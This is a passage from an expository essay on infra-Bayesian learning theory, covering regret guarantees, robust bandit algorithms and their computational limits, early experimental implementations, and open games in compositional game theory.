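An environment can also be better than any law in the learner's class would lead it to expect. In Matolcsi's example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. Today it is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as expected in a world run by Murphy. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and keeps its hand away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more than a burnt hand, so Murphy would never have allowed both just to cause a burn. The agent has no plan for such good luck and "might as well celebrate by touching the hot stove".

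Matolcsi himself calls the story a caricature, and it doesn't apply if the agent knows a law that explains most of its good luck. But the logical gap is real, and Kosoy gives a small example in the comments. On each turn the learner sees either $p$, with no loss, or $q$, with a loss of 1. It then plays either $a$, with no loss, or $b$, with a loss of 0.1. It knows nothing about the environment. Always playing $a$ is optimal, since Murphy will show $q$ every time and the learner will lose 1 per turn. Playing $b$ after every $p$ and $a$ otherwise is also optimal, because Murphy can only make the learner lose 0.1 by showing $p$, which spares it the loss of 1. In an environment that always shows $p$, this second policy needlessly loses 0.1 every turn, but its infra-Bayesian regret is still zero.

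Kosoy first answered the stove story by saying that a learner has to explore. Early chemists may also have looked foolish to onlookers, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi replied that his agent had finished exploring, and that good weather shouldn't cancel a guarantee about something it had already learned. Kosoy accepted that the regret bound doesn't forbid touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm would do so only if some plausible hypothesis made it look beneficial. That is probably true, but one could defend a classical learner in the same way, by saying that no natural algorithm would play Y just because the observations alternate. If both defences are allowed, the infra-Bayesian guarantee has less of an advantage.

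Kosoy also looked for a stricter requirement that would rule out the behaviour, but withdrew the first proposal in the same comment. Kosoy tentatively concluded that a learner with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, because it can never be sure that doing so has no undiscovered benefit.

The best repair Matolcsi had heard of was a law that the stove burns and that everything else causes an average loss of at most some fixed amount. He doubts that it works, because the average has to be taken over some period. A law about every stretch of 100 turns fails in an environment where runs of 0s and 1s grow longer and longer. A law about the agent's whole life has to include the length of that life, which violates the definition of learnability. If the class included laws that depend on the agent's lifespan, one could be that stoves burn the agent for half its life and then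 start turning things to gold. The agent could only test that law by burning itself for half its life.

Misleading messages also remain a problem. Suppose the learner's prior gives substantial weight to laws that require Murphy to send promises in Morse code and keep them, and very little to any other law that would produce Morse code. When a message arrives, the learner reasons that if Murphy had been free to choose whether to send it, he would have used that freedom to do more harm. It concludes that he must be following a law that also requires him to keep his promise, so it plays Y as instructed. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but Matolcsi points out that a prior that favours simple programs might also prevent it for a classical learner.

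Laws also don't help with irreversible mistakes. An ordinary environment is a law that leaves Murphy no choice, so Kosoy's two-button example is as much of a trap for an infra-Bayesian learner as for any other. The theorem about infra-POMDPs avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can always recover. This limit is the most serious one for AI safety, because Kosoy's case for theory rests partly on the danger of irreversible mistakes.

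### How weak are the guarantees?

Matolcsi concluded that the general guarantees anyone could prove about infra-Bayesian learners were "pretty weak", but better than those of classical theory when the hypothesis class doesn't include the true environment. Kosoy was more hopeful about finding a class of laws that is both rich and manageable, partly because deep learning shows that fairly simple algorithms can learn across many domains.

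Matolcsi's comparison is a little unfair to classical theory, which also has agnostic guarantees. These ensure that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in some given set, with no assumption about the environment. For example, Exp3, a bandit algorithm from the 1990s, does nearly as well as the best single action in hindsight on any sequence of losses. It would soon play X almost all the time in both the alternating and the square-free environments, without needing a law about multiples of 4 and 9.

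These guarantees are much less useful when the environment reacts to the learner. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the opponent might always copy the learner's previous move. A learner that always defects then soon faces constant defection and scores 1 per round. It has no regret by Exp3's standard, because cooperating against those same moves would have scored 0. But it could have scored 2 per round by cooperating throughout.

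Kosoy and Pathak explain that it is hard to guarantee that a learner competes with whole strategies instead of single moves. In reinforcement learning, such guarantees usually require an impractical amount of data. In bandit problems, the regret grows with the square root of the number of policies in the comparison set, so the guarantee is useless if the set is large.

Infra-Bayesianism offers a guarantee in between. Suppose the learner's class includes the law that the opponent cooperates at least 90% of the time after the learner cooperates, and may do anything after the learner defects. The best policy under this law is to cooperate every time, which earns at least 1.8 per round even if Murphy controls everything else. A learner with low regret will do nearly that well in the long run against any opponent who obeys the law, however complicated the opponent's reasons. A classical Bayesian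 learner has a comparable guarantee only if its class contains the opponent's exact strategy. Here the infra-Bayesian theorem provides more than either classical approach, and one can state the benefit without infra-Bayesian terms.

Later theorems have made such guarantees more precise. Matolcsi showed that regret eventually goes to zero, but not how fast. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extended the most general known theory of regret bounds for bandits and reinforcement learning to the infra-Bayesian setting, though their bounds are not quite as tight as the originals. Their learner forms its beliefs much as logical induction does. For a large class of bandit laws, Kosoy proved that regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as in the corresponding classical problem. These results resolve the doubt about speed, but they don't show which laws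 a learner needs to cope with the real world, and they don't deal with traps or with environments that are too favorable.

A different result weakens the case that learners need infra-Bayesianism to learn partial laws. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studied a version of Solomonoff induction with access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the oracle themselves. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. With access to it, the predictor's hypothesis class can include hypotheses that use the predictor's own forecasts.

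Suppose a law sets a computable lower and upper limit on the chance that the next bit is a 1, given the bits so far. Let $d_t$ be the distance by which the predictor's forecast for bit $t$ falls outside those limits. Kusum proves that in every environment that obeys the law,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\right]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the limits and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the law. If $K+C$ were 100, for example, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the limits would be at most about 3,500 over all time.

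The proof compares the predictor with a second one, which makes the same forecast when that forecast is within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. This second predictor is in the first one's hypothesis class, and Solomonoff-style predictors never fall more than a fixed amount behind any member of their class. If the first predictor kept forecasting outside the limits, it would fall behind by more than that amount, so these violations have to die out.

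When the two limits are equal, the law gives an exact probability, so this predictor also learns even bits that are 0 with probability 80%. Whether the ordinary predictor learns them is still an open question. This predictor is a single Bayesian mixture without any Murphy, and it learns every law of this kind at once. Kosoy had earlier proved a similar theorem for a broader kind of partial law, but with a forecaster built for the purpose.

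No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, and Kusum's theorem covers a predictor that only observes, so it guarantees nothing about a learner whose actions affect what happens next. Infra-Bayesianism therefore keeps its strongest claim, which is about acting in environments that respond to the learner, such as those that contain other agents.

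## Have infra-Bayesian theorems become algorithms that run?

A proof that a class of laws is learnable shows that a good learner exists, but not that a computer could run it in a reasonable time. Kosoy and two collaborators have worked on bandits, and their latest result, from October 2026, is an algorithm that provably runs in a manageable time, though only for a narrow class of laws. A different group wrote the first infra-Bayesian program in May 2026, using parts of the theory that Kosoy's algorithms don't use.

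### The robust bandit game

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) set out the problem that the later papers call robust bandits. This problem extends the infra-bandits described above by allowing infinitely many actions, or arms, and by letting the learner see an outcome that can contain more information than the reward.

Before play starts, Murphy picks a law from a class that the learner knows, without revealing which one. The law assigns a credal set to every arm. Each round then has four steps:

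1. The learner picks an arm.
2. Murphy picks a probability distribution from that arm's credal set.
3. Chance draws an outcome from the distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets a reward that depends on the arm and the outcome.

The benchmark is again what someone who knew the law could guarantee per round,

$$V^*=\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in h^*(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

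where $h^*(x)$ is the credal set that the true law assigns to arm $x$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for outcome $y$. As before, regret is the shortfall from $T\,V^*$ over $T$ rounds.

Kosoy illustrates the game with a city that resets the timing of its traffic lights every day to keep waiting times short. One road runs from a residential district to the beach, and another runs from there to the cinema. A third road crosses both, so there are two intersections. An arm is a choice of how long each light stays red and green, and the outcome is the number of trips on each road. If a light is red for 30 seconds and then green for 30, half the drivers stop and wait 15 seconds on average, so the average wait over all drivers is 7.5 seconds.

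The learner assumes that the expected number of trips on the crossing road is the same every day, as is the expected combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema. It assumes nothing about how people divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films and the lights. Someone who knew both constants would give the beach and cinema roads the same average wait, because Murphy can send everyone going to either place down the slower road. Any extra green time on the faster road would therefore be more useful on the crossing road.

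Ordinary bandit theory doesn't apply here because no setting of the lights has a fixed average result. Exp3, the older algorithm that competes with the best single action in hindsight, doesn't apply either, because there are infinitely many settings. Versions that handle infinitely many settings need similar settings to give similar rewards, but drivers might suddenly change their habits when a red light gets slightly longer.

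But when there are only a few arms, Exp3 already solves the problem. Whatever Murphy does, the best arm under the true law would have earned at least $V^*$ per round on average, so Exp3 has low regret because it nearly matches the best fixed arm. The new theory is therefore useful only when there are too many arms to try one by one.

### Learners that nobody could run efficiently

Kosoy's learner keeps track of all the laws that fit its observations. It picks the most favourable one and repeatedly plays the best arm for it until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the remaining set. If the favourable law was right, the learner earns the reward it expected. If not, it can discard many laws at once, which can't happen very often. This learner achieves the $\sqrt{T}$ regret mentioned earlier, apart from logarithmic factors. No learner can do better in general, because robust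 bandits include an ordinary bandit problem for which $\sqrt{T}$ is the best possible rate.

The theorem requires laws that fix some expected quantities exactly, as the traffic law fixes the total number of leisure trips. It doesn't cover laws that only set limits, such as "the train takes at most 40 minutes on average". Kosoy shows that this restriction is hard to remove. In one family of laws that only set limits, with arms in 21 dimensions, any learner's regret must grow at least like $T^{0.9}$, and the exponent gets closer to 1 as the dimension increases. Many of the laws that make infra-Bayesianism attractive only set limits, including the earlier one about an opponent who cooperates at least 90% of the time.

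The bound also gets worse when the law's equations are close to allowing no outcome. A small error about the law can then lead to a large error about what Murphy can do, just as slightly moving a line that grazes the edge of a disc can greatly change how much of the line lies inside. Kosoy proved that any bound of this type must depend on how close the equations are to allowing no outcome. The thesis left open how much computation the learner needs.

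Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turned this result into a general theory. They measure a problem's difficulty by how much a learner could lose under laws that it can't easily tell apart from its current predictions. If this loss shrinks fast enough as the predictions become more precise, and the learner can make good enough predictions, its regret grows like a power of $T$ with an exponent below 1. If the loss shrinks too slowly, no learner can achieve that.

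Their learner makes its predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each law has a bettor who bets against the market's odds whenever they conflict with that law. Another bettor makes money whenever the odds imply too much reward. The learner sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who kept winning would eventually have more than the total, which is impossible, so the odds can't conflict with the true law or overestimate reward for long.

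With this method, Appel and Kosoy reduced the regret bound for robust bandits from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions needed to describe the laws. They also covered problems in which actions change the state of the world. For the standard version of these problems, with finitely many states and actions, they reduced the growth of regret from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is now the number of episodes.

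The new bound grows faster with the number of states, $S$, so it beats the old one only after many episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale, this takes about $S^7A$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy did not try to make the calculations efficient, and they leave open whether any learner can achieve $\sqrt{T}$ regret in polynomial time in this setting. Such a learner exists if it can see Murphy's moves, but they consider that assumption unnatural.

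### An ellipsoid that grows

Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits that a learner can handle in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds, $T$. They also require regret to grow no faster than $T$ raised to some power below 1. Otherwise a very slow algorithm could qualify by delaying its heavy calculations until enough rounds had passed for its computing time to count as polynomial.

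In this class, the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. The reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the arm and the outcome. Each law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome. The learner combines the arm $x$ and the outcome $y$ into a single vector $(1,x,y)$. The vectors that satisfy the law's equations form a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The learner has to find out enough about this subspace, but not all of it, because a direction that Murphy never uses does the learner no harm.

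Without random noise, the learner could add a new direction to its map whenever it saw one. Since each outcome is noisy, it keeps an ellipsoid instead, which is long in the directions it has learned about and very thin in the others. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler learner plays in blocks. For a million rounds, each block has 10,000 rounds and works as follows:

1. The learner treats an outcome as possible for an arm if their combined vector lies inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no possible outcome, the learner picks that arm to learn about it. Otherwise it picks the arm whose worst possible outcome is best.
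2. It plays this arm 10,000 times and averages the outcomes, which reduces the noise to roughly one hundredth of its original size.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner stretches the ellipsoid towards it. If not, it leaves the ellipsoid alone.

In a block that ends without a stretch, Murphy did on average something that the learner had already allowed for, so the learner earned at least as much as it expected. It expected nearly $V^*$ or more, because a thin ellipsoid leaves out many of Murphy's real options and so makes the arms look better than they are. The shortfall is about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds. A block that does end with a stretch may go badly from start to finish and cost around 10,000 by itself. But each stretch increases the volume of the ellipsoid by at least 41%, and there is a limit to how large it can become, so these blocks are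 rare. With blocks of $n$ rounds, the regret is roughly

$$n+\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The best choice is $n=T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

This learner wastes time because it finishes every block even after an obvious surprise. The improved version checks the average after every round. Let $p(x,y)$ be the squared distance of $(1,x,y)$ from the centre of the ellipsoid, on a scale where the surface is at 1. The learner picks the arm with the highest value of

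$$\min_{y}\,\bigl[\,r(x,y)+\lambda\,p(x,y)\,\bigr],$$

so it considers every outcome but gives less weight to those far outside the ellipsoid. It ends the block once the number of rounds times $p$, calculated for the average outcome so far, reaches 1. A large surprise ends the block almost at once, while a small one has to persist. With $\lambda=\sqrt{T}$, the regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, again apart from logarithms. For a million rounds, this reduces the basic scale of the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

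Kosoy and Pathak proved the first bound mostly by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, then improved it to $\sqrt{T}$. Kosoy and Pathak had already stated exactly what a better result would be, so this is a good example of the kind of problem that AI provers can help solve faster.

The remaining difficulty is searching for the arm with the best worst case. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the search for the worst outcome as a maximisation, so the learner can do both searches at once. The result is a maximisation problem with at most nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock had shown in 2016 how to solve such problems to any accuracy in polynomial time.

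This is a real algorithm by the standard of theoretical computer science, but its guarantee is very weak for any realistic number of rounds. Suppose arms and outcomes each have two dimensions, the reward lies between −1 and 1, and the law is as far as possible from grazing the edge. Over a million rounds, Kosoy and Pathak's explicit bound on the regret is about 260 million, although the largest possible regret is 2 million. The bound drops below the largest possible regret only after about 200 billion rounds. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, so the algorithm may do far better in practice, but Kosoy and Pathak do not report running it.

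### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of these would let us solve a vast range of other problems efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

One such change is to replace the ball of arms with a cube. Suppose an arm is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each person in a network of acquaintances. Kosoy and Pathak construct a law under which an arm's guaranteed reward rises with

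$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{acquainted}}(x_i-x_j)^2.$$

The best arm has every number at −1 or 1, which splits the people into two groups. Each pair of acquaintances in different groups adds 4 to the sum. Finding the best arm therefore means separating as many pairs of acquaintances as possible, which computer scientists have known to be NP-hard since the 1970s. A network of 50 people has about a million billion possible splits. The learner already knows the law in this example, so the only difficulty is finding the best arm.

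The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a ball but the outcomes form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a serious limitation, because a simplex arises when the outcomes come from a finite list. Kosoy's thesis has an example of this kind, in which a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month and sees which of three symptoms appear. Even if the arms and outcomes both form balls, the problem becomes NP-hard if the arm can change how the law's equations weigh the parts of the outcome.

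In another example, choosing the best arm is easy when the law is known, but learning is still hard. Each law specifies a group of, say, 20 people, and Murphy must always show a network in which they all know one another. He may connect everyone else as he likes. Each arm is also a group of 20, and its reward is the proportion of its pairs who know each other. A learner who knew the law would choose the group it specifies. But if Murphy shows the same large network every round, a learner with low regret has to find 20 people in it who all know one another, which is NP-hard when the group size is part of the input.

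The traffic lights fall outside the tractable class too, because the possible durations and the possible numbers of trips each form a box, and the waiting time is a product of the two. Brute force could still find good settings for a city with two intersections, since NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the size of the problem. With thousands of intersections, the city would need to exploit some structure that Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm doesn't use.

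### How an infra-Bayesian changes its mind

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) wrote the first infra-Bayesian program in a project at SPAR, a research mentoring programme. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes it. The program is for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, and it uses the mathematics from Kosoy and Appel's original posts.

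That machinery solves a problem with learning from new information. Suppose a commuter's train usually runs, and getting to work on time is worth 1. If the line is disrupted, the commuter can take a taxi, which is worth 0.5 after the fare, or wait for a replacement bus, which is worth 1 if it comes in time and 0 if it doesn't. The commuter considers two forecasts possible but can't assign probabilities to them. In one, disruptions happen on 10% of days and the bus comes in time on 30% of those. In the other, disruptions happen on 90% of days, but the railway is used to them and the bus comes in time on 80%. Before leaving home, the commuter can work out what each plan is worth:

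| Plan if the line is disrupted | Disruptions rare | Disruptions common | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a taxi | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Wait for the bus | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Waiting for the bus is the better plan. Now suppose the commuter reaches the station and finds the line disrupted. If they update each forecast separately in the ordinary way, the bus has a 30% chance of coming in time under one forecast and 80% under the other. The worst case for the bus is now 30%, so the commuter takes a taxi and abandons a plan that already accounted for the disruption.

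Infra-Bayesianism avoids the conflict by keeping a record of what could have happened. Its basic object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. It values a reward $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps only the part of the distribution that fits it. The agent then adds the expected reward from the ruled-out possibilities to the offset. If $v$ is the expected reward on a disrupted day, the commuter's two forecasts become $0.1v+0.9$ and $0.9v+0.1$. These give the same four values as the table, so the commuter still waits for the bus. The agent then rescales all its a-measures together, which doesn't affect the choice.

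Gilboa and Schmeidler, the economists who had axiomatised the worst-case rule, published an equivalent update rule in 1993. Aryal and colleagues implemented it in code. An agent's beliefs can be an infinite set of a-measures, but only the set's corners can determine the worst case, and updating never adds corners. The program therefore stores a short list of corners and updates each one.

### What the program did

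Aryal and colleagues first checked that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when it has no Knightian uncertainty. They gave both agents the same hypotheses about two arms and the same random numbers, and both made the same choices in all four test environments. This is a good check on the code, but it doesn't show that their agent has any advantage over the Bayesian one.

In the next experiment, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second with a probability between 40% and 80%. These probabilities can change every round, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, the first arm would have paid 0.3 more per round. A Bayesian agent that chose the first arm could earn up to 0.5 less per round than the second arm would have paid.

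But the Bayesian agents in this comparison were certain of a single pair of probabilities at the edge of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm. Exp3 would do better than either in the long run, because it would get nearly as much reward as always choosing the second arm, whatever happened, and would move to the first arm if that one kept giving higher rewards. The infra-Bayesian agent never switches, because it assumes that past rewards don't help predict the next one.

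The third experiment was Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, a player who takes only the closed box expects $10\alpha$ dollars, and one who takes both expects $11-10\alpha$. These are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. The agent chose optimally, taking only the closed box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. They note that evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the prediction, also recommends taking only the closed box when the predictor is accurate. The experiment is therefore much less demanding than the problem the theorems address, in which learners have to discover how such games work.

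The most informative experiment was the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world that is all there is to it. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started with a definite one. The table gives the median regret, along with the proportion of runs in which the agent suffered a catastrophe, for agents that always choose the arm they currently value most:

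| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian who expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and exactly as well as one with the right prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior, because it kept avoiding an arm that was nearly always harmless.

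The infra-Bayesian could win by so much only because the Bayesian's prior was very wrong. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 pulls in which, in the risky world, each pull of the better-paying arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A Bayesian who gives probability $q$ to the risky world then expects $0.7-10q$ from that arm and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better-paying arm when $q$ is above 4%. A Bayesian who gave the two kinds of world even odds at the start should have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian.

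The paper's title is accurate only if you read "worst-case robustness" strictly. An agent that maximises its worst case will naturally have a better worst case than one that maximises something else. "Classical RL" here means a few Bayesian agents, and the large advantage appears only against agents whose priors Aryal and colleagues deliberately made wrong. They are open about most of this, including that caution makes their agent do worse in safe worlds. They also acknowledge that its worst-case regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, growth that Kosoy's bandit theorems rule out.

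### What the algorithms use, and what already existed

The two lines of work have surprisingly little in common. Kosoy and Pathak's learner needs only credal sets, a worst-case benchmark and a way to narrow down the law, which combine ideas from imprecise probability with standard methods from bandit theory. It has no a-measures, offsets or infra-Bayesian updating, so it doesn't use most of the generality in the original posts.

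Aryal and colleagues use a-measures, but most of their experiments barely need them. The agent doesn't update its beliefs in Newcomb's problem, and it has only one a-measure in the comparison with an ordinary Bayesian. The offset in the a-measures could affect the agent's choices in the trap bandit. Testing this would require comparing the agent with another that also judges by the worst case but updates each possibility separately, and Aryal and colleagues don't report such a test.

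They don't test their agent against existing robust methods either. Researchers in reinforcement learning have planned for worst cases since at least 2005, using robust Markov decision processes, in which an adversary can choose the probabilities of an action's outcomes from a given set. Engineers usually start with a simulator, assume that the real world differs from it by no more than a certain amount, and train the system in the simulator to cope with any difference up to that size.

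Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions. The adversary's options can form any closed convex set, and the learner has to discover them by acting in the real environment. This matters in the cases they have in mind, such as a household robot that can predict how objects will move but not what people will do. Earlier researchers had already studied the same learning problem as a game between two players with opposite interests, and Appel and Kosoy improved their $T^{2/3}$ bound.

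For simpler games without states, Kosoy compares the 2024 results with an algorithm by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband. That algorithm's regret bound grows with the square root of the number of rounds and with the number of moves available to each player. Exp3 has a better bound, which doesn't depend on how many moves the opponent has. Kosoy proved that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds if the possible games differ clearly enough from one another, but this bound multiplies the logarithm by the number of pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3. When each player has ten moves, that factor is more than 200 billion, so Exp3 has the better guarantee for any game of realistic length.

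The advance over earlier work is therefore clearest when there are infinitely many arms and the law consists of exact linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak's result in this case is external, because one can describe the problem without infra-Bayesian terms, as a repeated game against a constrained opponent.

### The distance to a large model

Nobody could train a language model with these algorithms. Kosoy and Pathak's learner works only if someone specifies in advance which coordinates describe the outcome and how the reward depends on them. It also stores a table with a row and a column for every coordinate of the arm and the outcome. With a million coordinates, the table would have a trillion entries, and a large model has far more than a million adjustable numbers. Bandit problems have no state, whereas an AI agent that writes software changes the state of its files with every action. Appel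 and Kosoy's theory allows for states, but their learner is not efficient even when there are only a few.

Aryal and colleagues list large sets of hypotheses, continuous states and function approximation among the problems they have not solved. Function approximation, which every large model depends on, means using something like a neural network to estimate values that are too numerous to store. They say work on multi-step decisions is already under way.

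An engineer with a small control problem and reliable equations might use Kosoy and Pathak's method sooner, if someone writes the code and it performs much better than its guarantee. But the method would still not address the irreversible mistakes that make Kosoy want a theory. Even in the trap bandit, an agent that loses 1,000 can pull another arm on the next round.

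## Do open games and categorical cybernetics compute anything new?

Jules Hedges was running models built from open games in 2019, a year before Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism. The software works, and companies have commissioned models made with it. It is still unclear whether anyone has learned something from it that they would not have learned from ordinary game theory. The same question applies to categorical cybernetics and categorical deep learning, which use related mathematics to describe systems that learn.

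### The four parts of an open game

Suppose a farmer delivers apples or pears to a shop, and the shop sets a price and passes 70% of its takings back to the farmer. The shop's side of this arrangement is an open game. As Ghani and colleagues define it, an open game has four parts:

- A set of strategies, $\Sigma$. The shop's strategies are rules that give a price for each kind of fruit.
- A play function, $P:\Sigma\times X\to Y$, which turns a strategy and an observation into a move. If the rule is to charge £2 for apples and apples arrive, the price is £2.
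- A coplay function, $C:\Sigma\times X\times R\to S$, which works out what to pass back. If the shop takes £100, the farmer gets £70.
- A best-response relation, $B$, which pairs each current choice of strategies with the strategies that the players would like to use in reply.

The best responses depend on a context, which consists of the history $x$ and a function $k:Y\to R$ that gives the payoff from each possible move. The shop needs to know only $x$ and $k$ to choose a price, however complicated the rest of the game is. This simplification makes it possible to analyse a game piece by piece.

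### Two stalls, one game

A baker and a butcher each decide whether to set up a market stall in the square or at the station. Either earns 1 if they are alone, but they attract more customers together. If both choose the square, the baker earns 3 and the butcher 2. If both choose the station, the baker earns 2 and the butcher 3. The ordinary payoff matrix, with the baker's payoff first, is:

| | Butcher in the square | Butcher at the station |
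|---|---|---|
| Baker in the square | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Baker at the station | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Building this from open games starts with the baker alone. The baker observes nothing, so a strategy is a choice of place. The play function returns that place, the coplay function passes nothing back, and the best response is whichever place has the higher value of $k$. The butcher's piece is identical. Neither piece contains the numbers in the matrix, because those belong to the context.

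Now put the two pieces side by side. If the baker currently plays $\sigma_1$ and the butcher $\sigma_2$, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are their payoffs, the rule for combining the pieces gives each player a separate context:

$$k_1(y)=q_1(y,\sigma_2),\qquad k_2(y)=q_2(\sigma_1,y).$$

For example, if the baker is in the square and the butcher is at the station, then $k_1$ is 1 for the square and 2 for the station, so the baker would rather be at the station. Meanwhile $k_2$ is 2 for the square and 1 for the station, so the butcher would rather be in the square. Doing this for all four combinations gives:

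| Current choices | Baker's best reply | Butcher's best reply | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the square | Square | Square | Yes |
| Baker in the square, butcher at the station | Station | Square | No |
| Baker at the station, butcher in the square | Square | Station | No |
| Both at the station | Station | Station | Yes |

A pair of choices is an equilibrium if it is a best response to itself. The matrix gives the same two equilibria, since they are the cells where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Ghani and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for any number of players and any payoffs.

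Pieces can also follow one another. Suppose the butcher sees where the baker has gone before choosing. The butcher now has four strategies, each a rule such as "go wherever the baker goes" or "always go to the station". With the baker's two choices, that makes eight combinations, three of which are equilibria. In one of these, the butcher always goes to the station, so the baker goes there too. Economists usually reject this equilibrium because the butcher's rule is an empty threat. If the baker did go to the square, the butcher would earn 2 by following and only 1 by going to the station. The composition rule keeps this equilibrium because it tests the butcher's strategy only against what the baker actually does.

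### What composition adds

The theorem about agreement is a necessary check on the theory, but it also means that open games give the same equilibria as classical game theory. *Composing games into complex institutions* (2021), an account of the theory for people who design institutions, states that the compositional version overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory, and calls it "a representational advance".

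Writing a game as a set of connected pieces doesn't make its equilibria easier to find in general either. If ten stallholders each had ten places to choose from, there would be ten billion combinations. Checking whether one of them is an equilibrium is easy, because each stallholder has only nine alternatives to consider. Finding one is harder. Computer scientists showed in the 2000s that when players can randomise, there is probably no fast general method, even for two players.

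Open games make modelling easier. People can reuse the baker's piece in another market, or replace it with a baker who watches the weather, without rewriting the butcher's. Software can check that the pieces fit, which prevents someone from connecting a price to an input meant for a kind of fruit, and it can work out each player's context automatically. This could help a good deal with large systems. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer and colleagues, 2025) points out that blockchain protocols rarely run in isolation, and that studying the incentives in each one separately often misses how they interact.

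### The open game engine at work

The open game engine is a language for building such models, embedded in the programming language Haskell. The user describes each piece by its inputs, its outputs and the payoffs that flow back, then joins the pieces. To analyse the combined model, the user supplies a strategy for every player and a context. The engine then checks whether any player could do better by changing strategy.

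The mathematical version of this check gives only a yes or a no. Hedges explains in the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) that the software also lists, for each decision, the player's move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. An analyst can rerun the check with different parameters to see where the incentives change. Most serious models use the version of the theory in *Bayesian open games* (2019), which allows for chance and private information.

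The best-documented example concerns Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain as a chain of blocks. A proposer adds a block, and validators vote on which block is the latest legitimate one. CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) describes a simplified model with one proposer and two validators. Each player gets a reward later if their choice is on the chain with the most votes. Running the model in the engine confirmed that no player gains by deviating when the others are honest.

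The modellers then considered an attack in which the previous proposer holds back a block until the current, honest proposer has published one. The validators then see two candidates with no votes. Voting for the honest block is an equilibrium if both validators do it, but so is voting for the attacker's. The protocol therefore gave them no reason to reject the late block.

The flaw is real, but other researchers had already described the attack, and one of them, Barnabé Monnot, had pointed the modellers to the problem. The modellers also had to add the late block by hand, because open games don't represent time and a player who decides when to send a message is hard to model in the engine. With the late block added, each validator wants to do what the other does, much like the baker and the butcher, so a two-by-two table would have shown the same two equilibria.

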